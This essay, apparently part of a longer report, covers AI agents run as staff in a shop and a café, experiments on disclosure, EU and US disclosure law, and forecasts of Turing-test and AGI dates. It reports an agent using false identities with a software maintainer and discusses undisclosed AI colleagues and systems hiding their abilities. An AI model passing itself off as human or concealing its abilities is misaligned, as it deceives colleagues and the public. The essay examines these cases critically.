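The people Luna hired knew their manager was an AI. Felix Johnson, who earned $24 an hour, told the New York Times that Luna checked in often over Slack and had a kind tone, but that its choice of stock was "very all over the place". The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints the article, says scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks.

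Luna made most of the daily decisions, but people kept control of the important ones. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Luna told Sherwood News in an interview that it asked people at the lab to approve large purchases and policy changes.

The dismissal that made headlines in August 2026 was also a joint decision. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* points out that somebody had to tell it to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended letting the employee go, and staff at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Human managers forget policies too, so this lapse would not reveal that a manager is an AI, but Luna's tolerance of lateness was unusual. In July, running on the newer model Claude Fable 5, Luna recorded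 "no issue" when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, with an AI agent called Mona in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, held phone interviews and made job offers without human help. According to Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. They didn't need this evidence to tell that Mona was an AI, but the shelf shows how quickly colleagues collect and share examples of odd behavior.

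Some companies sell agents as colleagues while openly labelling them as AI. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won’t Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) describes Junior, an "AI employee" from the start-up Kuse AI, which began messaging a sales team at 5:47 one morning because nobody had followed up three proposals. A human colleague who did this every week would attract comment, but Junior is labelled as an AI and does not have to keep human hours.

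Agents may also conceal their identity from people outside a company. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities with a software maintainer, who rejected its code.

### What changes when people know

Experiments suggest that people treat a machine differently once they know it is a machine, even if its behaviour stays the same. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Participants played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Each participant played with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about which it was and told others the opposite.

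The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought the bots were human. Participants who knew their partner was a bot stayed biased against it, even when it kept cooperating.

The effect on sales can be much larger. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as its inexperienced staff. Telling customers about the chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot had less knowledge and empathy.

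People may also feel less obliged to treat a machine fairly. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but were less willing to cooperate in return. This may help explain why Anthropic's employees were so happy to take free tungsten cubes from Claudius, when few of them would have tried to put a human shopkeeper out of business.

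These results give an operator a reason to keep an agent secret, but being found out may do more damage than disclosing it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments on a related case, people who use AI for their work. Those who admitted it lost some trust, but those exposed by someone else lost more. The operator of an undisclosed AI analyst would have far more to admit than a person who had used a chatbot to draft a report.

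The experiments involved strangers, and most of the tasks were short. A customer can hang up on a sales call, but a colleague who needs the monthly figures has to keep dealing with the analyst and can see whether the figures are right. That experience might reduce the bias over time. The prisoner's dilemma result is evidence against this, but one session of a game is very different from a year of working with an analyst whose figures are always correct.

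### The duty to disclose in Europe

Keeping the AI analyst secret in the European Union would now probably be illegal. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk category (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

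A provider is broadly a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that providers' duties extend to chatbots used only by a company's own staff. Someone who built an AI analyst on another company's language model would probably count as the analyst's provider.

The article has two exceptions to this duty:

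- The provider doesn't have to inform people if it is obvious from the context, to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person, that they are dealing with an AI.
- The duty doesn't cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public uses them to report a crime.

Neither exception would help the analyst's operator. If she passes as human, it can't be obvious that she is an AI, so a better imitation makes the first exception harder to use. Under the second, a police force might be able to place an undercover AI analyst in a company it suspected of fraud, but only if the law authorised the system and provided safeguards.

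In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus delayed several other parts of the EU's AI Act, including the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. It did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that the law also gave providers more time to comply with a separate duty to mark synthetic text, sound and images. Systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026.

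The law firm Ropes & Gray describes Article 50 as four separate obligations and points out that one system can trigger several. An AI analyst with a synthetic face could do so. Companies that use deepfakes must normally disclose them, and the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events. The fake executives at Arup would fit that definition, but an invented analyst's face might not. Her operator would still have to disclose that she is an AI. Violations of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

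### State laws in the United States

American state laws on bots mostly protect customers and voters. As the table shows, they barely cover an AI that talks only to its colleagues.

| Law | When disclosure is required | Would it cover an AI analyst who deals only with colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Someone uses a bot online to mislead people about its identity, in order to sell something or influence a vote | Probably not, since she is doing neither, and a private team chat is not a public website |
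| Utah's AI law of 2024, amended in 2025 | A consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI, or a licensed professional uses one in a high-risk interaction | No, because colleagues are not consumers |
| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | A business uses a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could take for a human | No, for the same reason |
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | A companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | No, because the law excludes bots used only for business operations |

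Luna's interviews in San Francisco probably fell outside both California laws too, because Luna was offering jobs, not goods, and wasn't a companion. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. That rule would have been relevant if the shop had been in Chicago, but it concerns the decisions an AI influences, not whether an employee is human.

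Other laws still limit secret placements. An operator who takes a salary under an invented person's name would probably commit fraud and would have to lie on employment and tax forms. Christina Chapman was sentenced to prison for such offences, and no bot law was involved. If the employer knows about the agent but the team doesn't, most of these laws give the team no clear right to find out.

### Counterfeit people

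The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much stricter rules. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he compared AI systems that pass as human with counterfeit money. He argued that people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as someone with beliefs and intentions. This habit is normally useful, but a company can exploit it with machines that pass as human, and can make as many of them as it likes.

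If people can't tell who is real, they may fall for manipulation or stop trusting anyone they haven't met in person. Dennett thought this would threaten democracy, which depends on the informed consent of citizens. He therefore wanted heavy penalties for making counterfeit people or passing them on, as with forged banknotes. He also proposed a watermark like the pattern on many banknotes that copying machines detect and won't copy.

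*AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, provides some evidence of this wider loss of trust. Participants read Airbnb host profiles. When they believed that some were written by humans and others by AI, they trusted hosts less if they suspected that an AI had written the profile. A team that had just discovered that its analyst was an AI might similarly distrust its next remote recruit, who might be a real person with a slow connection and a formal writing style.

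The comparison with money fails in one respect, because a forged banknote is worthless once discovered, while an analyst's forecast may be just as accurate after her colleagues learn that she is a machine. The deception instead harms her colleagues, who may have confided in her, covered for her when she claimed to be ill, or supported her for a promotion that a human rival wanted.

Clearly labeling a humanlike agent as AI avoids most of this damage and keeps the practical advantages of a voice and a name. A manager can still interrupt the agent and ask follow-up questions without learning new software, and the agent doesn't have to hide how fast it works. Employers therefore have a good economic reason to disclose the agent, as well as a legal one in Europe.

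Labels have limits, however. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program when she tried it in the 1960s, but he recalled that she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Dennett's worry about manipulation therefore also applies to labelled agents, though less strongly. A label can also get lost, as it did for some of Kyle's LinkedIn connections. A note in the staff handbook would not help a supplier who receives a forwarded email, so the label needs to appear next to the agent's name in every message and on every call.

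In an office job, labeling an AI colleague as an AI seems worthwhile. The employer mainly loses the cooperation of people who would treat the same colleague worse if they knew it was a machine. The sales experiment shows that this loss can be large, but avoiding it would mean continuing to deceive those people.

### Testing agents that have to be labelled

Disclosure makes it impossible to measure whether colleagues would have noticed the machine on their own. The month-long trial sketched earlier, in which managers don't know which analysts are AI agents, would therefore be hard to run in the EU. Staff would agree months in advance that some new colleagues might be machines, but they wouldn't be told at the first meeting whether a particular colleague was one. The AI Act does exempt systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption might cover an agent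 built specially for the trial, but probably not a commercial product.

Researchers can still compare the quality of human and AI work without hiding an AI from anyone, by labelling some of the human analysts' reports as AI. In an invented example, managers accept 80% of human reports labelled as human, 56% of human reports labelled as AI, and 50% of AI reports labelled as AI. The label alone lowers acceptance by 24 percentage points, since the first two groups contain the same kind of work. The AI's work lowers it by another 6 points, since the last two groups carry the same label. Researchers would still have to deceive the managers about the mislabelled human reports, so they would need to tell them the truth afterwards.

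Labelling an agent as AI also changes how people behave towards it. Anthropic's staff tried to trick Claudius from the first day, so its losses partly reflect how well it resisted pranks. If customers had not known it was an AI, it might have made more money running the same shop, because they would have asked for fewer discounts.

News reports are a poor way to estimate how many undisclosed agents exist, because an agent that colleagues never suspect will not make the news. Ten exposed agents could mean that ten operators tried or that a thousand did. Disclosure rules may make such estimates even less reliable, because law-abiding companies will label their agents, and the remaining secret ones will mostly belong to people who are willing to break the law and have good reasons to keep quiet.

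An employer could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of remote staff to come to an office. If all 200 workers in a sample turn out to be human, the share of AI agents among the remote staff is probably below about 1.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. An operator could send an accomplice, so the employer would also have to check that each visitor does the job. A manager could ask them to open last month's forecast and explain how they made it.

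## How forecasts of the event have fared, 1950 to 2026

A forecast that AI agents will secretly hold office jobs would be almost impossible to score, because nobody can count the agents that colleagues never suspect. Most forecasters have therefore chosen events that are easier to observe. Some predicted when a machine would pass a particular Turing test. Others predicted when AI agents would do employees' work, without suggesting that the agents would hide that they were AI. A forecaster can be right about one of these events and wrong about the other.

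### Turing's forecast

In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would win at least 30% of five-minute games against an average interrogator. The earliest clear success in a three-party test came about 25 years late. In an experiment that Jones and Bergen released in March 2025, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games.

With minimal instructions and no persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 38%. Both results met Turing's prediction, even though judges correctly identified the human in most games.

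An older model might have succeeded sooner if somebody had run the right test. Suppose a judge forms a separate opinion of each party, picks the one that seems human, and guesses if both or neither do. The expected win rate is then:

win rate = 50% + (pass rate − human baseline) / 2

In the 2024 two-party experiment, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and real people did 67% of the time, so the formula gives GPT-4 a win rate of 43.5%. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, which gives it a win rate of 27.5%, a little above the 23% it won in the later three-party games. The estimate is rough, but GPT-4 would probably have met Turing's mark in 2024.

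If the claim for Eugene Goostman is right, Turing's prediction came true in 2014, only 14 years late. A common objection is that Turing's 30% was a prediction and not a pass mark. That is a good reason to reject the headline that a computer had "passed the Turing test", but 30% is still the right number for scoring his prediction. The better objections are that there were few judges and that the program's persona excused most of its failures.

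Turing also underestimated the storage the machine would need. LLaMa-3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 6,500 times his estimate of 10⁹. But a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, came close to the 30% success rate he had predicted, with about 20 times the storage he expected. It fooled 9 of 31 judges, or 29%, in the Ariel University team's five-minute three-party test. With so few judges, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 45%.

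Turing was much more cautious about harder tests. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. Judges in the recent text games could ask whatever they liked, so his forecast was far too pessimistic if taken literally. If he meant a long examination by determined questioners, nobody has yet run a test that would show whether he was right.

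### The long test on Metaculus

Metaculus asks its users for a range of dates and publishes the community's median, the date by which it sees an even chance of the event. For Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test, the median moved later while chatbots were getting better:

| When | Median date for a pass |
|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | July 2028 |
| When 171 people had forecast | 4 December 2028 |
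| August 2025 | March 2029 |
| September 2025 | 11 April 2029 |
| October 2025 | 10 May 2029 |
| November 2025 | 10 May 2029 |

The earliest value comes from the description of *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. The others come directly from Metaculus, where there were only 175 forecasters by October.

The delay doesn't have to mean that forecasters had lost confidence in AI. As long as someone gives a pass an 18% chance in each coming year, their median date stays about three and a half years away, so it moves back a day every day. The Metaculus median did almost exactly this in autumn 2025, moving back 29 days in the 28 days between 19 September and 17 October.

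The forecasters were also very uncertain. In October 2025, a summary of the long-test forecast, shown beside Barnett's 2020 question on the Kurzweil-Kapor wager, gave a 25% chance of a pass by 9 November 2026 and a 75% chance by October 2033. No known trial has met the conditions, which is consistent with a forecast that gave a pass by now only about one chance in four.

Forecasters were much more confident about the wager. They gave Kurzweil about an 88% chance when the Manifold market opened and 85% in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The October forecast for Barnett's test implies only about a 54% chance by the end of 2029, if the probability rises steadily between the median and the 75% date. The wager's test is easier in that its judges and foils need not be AI experts, but its ranking rule makes it harder in one important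 respect. The looser requirement for judges and foils hardly seems enough to explain a difference of 31 percentage points.

The more likely explanation is that someone has promised to hold the test for the wager. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a committee and a deadline, while Barnett's question depends on an organisation choosing to recruit experts for a two-hour test and publish the result. Different people also answered the two questions, 525 for the wager and 175 for the two-hour test.

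Traders on Manifold gave Kurzweil worse odds, putting his chance at 60% in July 2025 in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The page for Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a related market at 52% in November. One trader argued that no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose even if a capable model exists. Another thought Kurzweil or Kapor might concede before anyone held a test.

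When the wager ends, readers can compare these forecasts by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower score is better. If Kurzweil wins, Metaculus's 85% will score 0.02 and Manifold's 52% will score 0.23. If he loses, Metaculus will score 0.72 and Manifold 0.27. A single wager can't show which site has better forecasters.

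### A forecast about a test that nobody held

On 24 September 2021, someone asked on Metaculus when the Loebner Prize would award its silver medal, for passing the Turing test in text. The contest had not taken place for two years. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. The question closed on 27 October, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) records the result as "Ambiguous".

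The obvious explanation is that the contest ended, so there was no longer a committee to award the medal. Whatever the reason, nobody could score the five forecasts, so someone who expected fluent machines by 2025 got the same result as someone who didn't expect them until 2060.

A forecast of this kind combines two separate chances:

chance of a reported pass = chance that someone holds the test × chance that the machine passes if they do

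Suppose forecasters thought a machine would have a 90% chance of passing Barnett's test if someone ran it by the end of 2029, but only a 60% chance that anyone would. Their forecast would be 54%, the figure implied above. Forecasters who were certain the test would be run, but gave the machine a 54% chance of passing, would arrive at the same figure. Readers therefore can't tell from the published forecast how much of the doubt is about AI and how much is about whether anyone will run the test.

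Forecasters can avoid relying on an organiser by asking when a machine will be capable of passing, whether or not anyone tests it. The Manifold market takes this approach, as did a group of forecasters called Samotsvety (2023). But this leaves no clear event to settle the question, so somebody has to judge what would have happened in a test that never took place. It would be better to ask whether a named organisation will run the test by a given date and, as a second question, what the result will be if it does. If the test never happens, the site cancels the second question.

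The Loebner silver medal also shows how a forecast can be wrong in substance without counting as wrong. The medal was for fooling half the judges. GPT-4.5 fooled more than half in five-minute games in 2025, and GPT-5 later did so in fifteen-minute games. These weren't Loebner contests, and the judges were students and online workers. But if GPT-4.5's result would have earned the medal, the median forecast date, July 2031, was more than six years too late.

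### Adding a model car to the test

Metaculus's best-known AI question is about the first "general AI" system. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and also complete tasks involving a model car, exam questions and programming problems.

Such a system arrives only when it meets its last condition, so it can't arrive before a machine can pass the Turing test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a machine can pass the two-hour test by 2031, and a 50% chance that one can assemble the car by then. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 30%. If a machine could assemble the car only when one could also pass the test, the chance of both would be 50%, still below the 60% for the test alone. Requiring one system to do both makes the date later still, because a company that wants a convincing chatbot has little reason to give it robot arms.

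The medians for June and October 2026 come from Metaculus. Some of the earlier ones come from other pages that recorded them: the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar for October 2022, The Decoder for the period soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a Manifold page for December 2025, and the Longterm Wiki for February 2026.

| When | Median date for general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | About 18 years |
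| 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | About 8 years |
| December 2025 | May 2033 | 7.4 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4 years |

The largest change came before most of these dates, when the median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year, according to The Decoder. It then hardly moved for three years, until it came forward by more than two years on Metaculus between June and October 2026. Nobody is known to have run a two-hour Turing test in those four months, so the forecasters must have been reacting to other signs of progress.

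The general AI median also gives an indirect forecast for the Turing test, because general AI would need to have passed the two-hour test. Consistent forecasters should therefore see at least an even chance that a machine will pass it by 8 November 2030. The median for the test alone could be much earlier. In late 2025 the median for general AI was four years later than the one for Barnett's test. The car and the other tasks probably explain some of that difference, though Barnett's test also has stricter requirements for its judges.

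Metaculus has an easier question about a "weakly general" AI. The AI must pass the kind of Turing test that would win it the Loebner silver medal and meet three other conditions, including a test of whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a judge can adapt to exploit a model's weaknesses.

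In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, just under two years away. Eighteen months later, the median was 23 June 2028, still two years away. By October 2026 it had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, which was less than a year away but about nine months later than the December 2024 median.

Forecasters on related questions don't always agree. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) expected a wait of 1.3 years between a silver-medal pass and general AI. But in June 2026, the median dates for general AI and weakly general AI, which can't arrive before a silver-medal pass, were more than four and a half years apart. A difference between two medians needn't equal the median wait, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Only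 41 people had answered the question about the wait, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the larger crowd deserves more weight.

### Why Manifold's date is hard to use

Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* forecast the year in which an AI will exist that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The market lists Barnett's question and the Kurzweil-Kapor wager as suitable sources for the test's rules. It should therefore be a useful comparison for Metaculus, but its headline number is easy to misread.

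Stored copies of the market's page show an "expected" year of 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. Two copies from the same day in March 2026 show different years, 2036 and 2038. A copy dated December 2025 shows 2032, but it is probably an older version of the page because it shows much less trading than the April 2025 copy.

The market assigns a probability to each year, and its headline date is the average of those years weighted by probability, so even an accurate copy of the headline wouldn't give the median. Small probabilities on distant years can make the average much later without changing the median. When the headline was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median no later than 2029. The Information has reported that Manifold's traders considered AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If 2036 came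 from this headline, it was an average reported as a median.

Another problem with the average is that 2049, according to the traders, stands for that year and every later one, because the market has to have a final year. A trader who thinks machines will never pass has to bet on 2049. This limits how far such bets can pull the average, but it makes the average meaningless as a date for those traders.

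The value of 2046 is particularly hard to believe. In November 2025, Manifold's traders gave the wager's test a 52% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Even if all of those passes came in 2029 and all the remaining probability went to 2049, the average would be:

0.52 × 2029 + 0.48 × 2049 ≈ 2039

If the 2046 forecast reflected traders' real views, they became far more pessimistic in six months, while Metaculus forecasters became slightly more optimistic about general AI. An error in the figure, or a few large bets in a market with little trading, would explain the 2046 date at least as well. The odds on the wager are a much better guide to what Manifold's traders thought, because a yes-or-no market doesn't produce an average that could be misread.

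### Panels of forecasters

Samotsvety's forecast came from eight people with good records on shorter-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and technology within the next year. They met in January 2023 to forecast when an AI would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. At least half the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human players. The group told its members to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore edge cases, such as a powerful AI that some trick question would still expose.

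On average, the group's members gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their median years averaged 2041 but ranged from 2034 to 2060, even though they had discussed the question together. Not long before, the group had given only a 32% chance by late 2042. It attributed the increase partly to having spent more time thinking about the question and partly to its members' experience with the latest systems.

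Samotsvety's average date for a 10% chance was 2026. If no capable machine exists by the end of the year, that won't count against the group, because its forecast implies a 90% chance of this outcome. A critic would need many 10% forecasts to check whether about one in ten came true.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, with 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. It asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could do all of the following:

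- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions across many fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One team had argued that a machine might meet the Turing test condition within a decade if language models kept improving at their recent pace. Most participants evidently gave this argument less weight, or thought another condition would take longer.

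In 2022, the superforecasters gave the event only a 5% chance of happening before 2035. The Metaculus forecast of October 2026 implies about a two-thirds chance of general AI by then, even though its definition of general AI requires a robot to build a car and the 2022 question required nothing physical. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because the evidence has changed enormously since 2022. When the superforecasters answered, none of them had seen ChatGPT or a chatbot that beats real people at seeming human.

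After the tournament, the institute also asked participants about a different event, in which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar extent. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, ten years after their median date for a machine that could pass the two-hour test and meet the other conditions. The experts gave it 25%. The comparison is imperfect because the survey had more respondents than the original question and offered no reward for accuracy, but it suggests that participants saw holding a convincing conversation and taking over people's jobs as very different achievements.

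### Predictions of AI employees

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI companies would have something like a drop-in remote worker by about 2027. A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can take over a remote employee's accounts and duties without the employer having to redesign the job. He described an agent that knows the company and "can work on a problem independently for weeks". *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of forecasts that quotes his description, put the chance of such an agent at 65%.

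Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, so the best available check is the trend in METR's time horizons. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reaching four working weeks, or 160 hours, would take two more doublings, or about seven months. His forecast would then come true in mid-2027, but with an agent that fails at half of four-week tasks.

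An employer would want a higher success rate. The estimated 80% horizon is about seven hours, and reaching 160 hours would take four and a half doublings, or 16 months, which is early 2028. Both dates assume that the trend continues and that METR's self-contained tasks resemble a job. Agents did worse on the freelance projects, where evaluators accepted only 15.8% of the best agent's work in July 2026.

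Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was bolder about timing, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. Agents did get staff roles in 2025, in Anthropic's shop and Ratliff's start-up, but they did the work badly. In October the best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably. Altman's "might" makes the prediction hard to refute, but these results don't support his claim about companies' output.

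Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, said in April 2025 that AI "virtual employees" could start to appear on company networks within a year. He expected them to have their own memories, roles and accounts, and was mainly concerned about how companies would secure those accounts. By April 2026, Luna had a budget and a Slack account and was managing human staff in San Francisco. Clinton was right that the first AI employees could appear by then. They were not yet common, but he had not predicted that they would be.

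In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, Ben Mann put the "50th percentile chance" of some kind of superintelligence at about 2028. His date is sometimes grouped with these predictions, but he gave no date by which AI would pass the economic Turing test, which he described in the same interview. Because 2028 was his median forecast, he gave about even odds that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of that year.

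Anthropic's official forecast is for an earlier date. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected "powerful AI systems", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the company's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed something similar in September 2025, and explains why its author is sceptical. Such systems would be easier to recognise as AI unless they also learned to hide their abilities, because colleagues would soon notice a remote analyst who quickly solved open problems in biology.

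All of these people were predicting ability, and none said that colleagues would mistake the agents for humans. Some traders think the difference is small. In a discussion on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of them argued that hours of questioning by an AI expert was "not totally dissimilar" from the remote-worker standard. The comparison is reasonable in that both require broad knowledge, but the expert never has to rely on work the AI did a month earlier, as a colleague would.

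Metaculus forecasters appear to see a much larger gap. In October 2025 they gave a machine an 85% chance of passing the wager's test before 2030. They gave only a 13% chance that an AI would by then meet a version of Suleyman's challenge, which requires turning $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The second forecast may be lower partly because few human employees could do that either, and because somebody would have to let an AI try with real money. Still, the two numbers would probably have been closer if forecasters had thought two hours of convincing conversation was good evidence of commercial ability.

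### Which forecasts came too early

People who predicted when a machine would pass a short conversational test have usually named dates that were too early. Turing's was off by 25 years, and for most of the intervening period researchers had no method that was likely to work. GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline in 2024, but just a year later judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did real people.

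That speed explains why the dates forecast in 2022 now look too late. Those dates are still decades away, so no result has proved the forecasts wrong, and the evidence against them comes mainly from later forecasts. Forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, as the many optimistic predictions before 2000 showed. The move from 2057 to 2031 in a single year mostly shows that the crowd had not expected GPT-4.

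The most modest predictions of AI employees have been the most accurate. Clinton's required only that a few agents have accounts, and that happened on time. Altman's stronger claim about output was premature, and the deadline for Aschenbrenner's is still a year away.

Forecasts of a long adversarial test can't be scored until someone holds one. The wager is the most likely to produce an answer, because its deadline is the end of 2029 and two people have money at stake, but the result will apply only to two-hour interviews. None of these forecasters predicted when an undisclosed AI would pass as a human colleague for months, and the laws now requiring disclosure make it less likely that anyone will openly demonstrate this.
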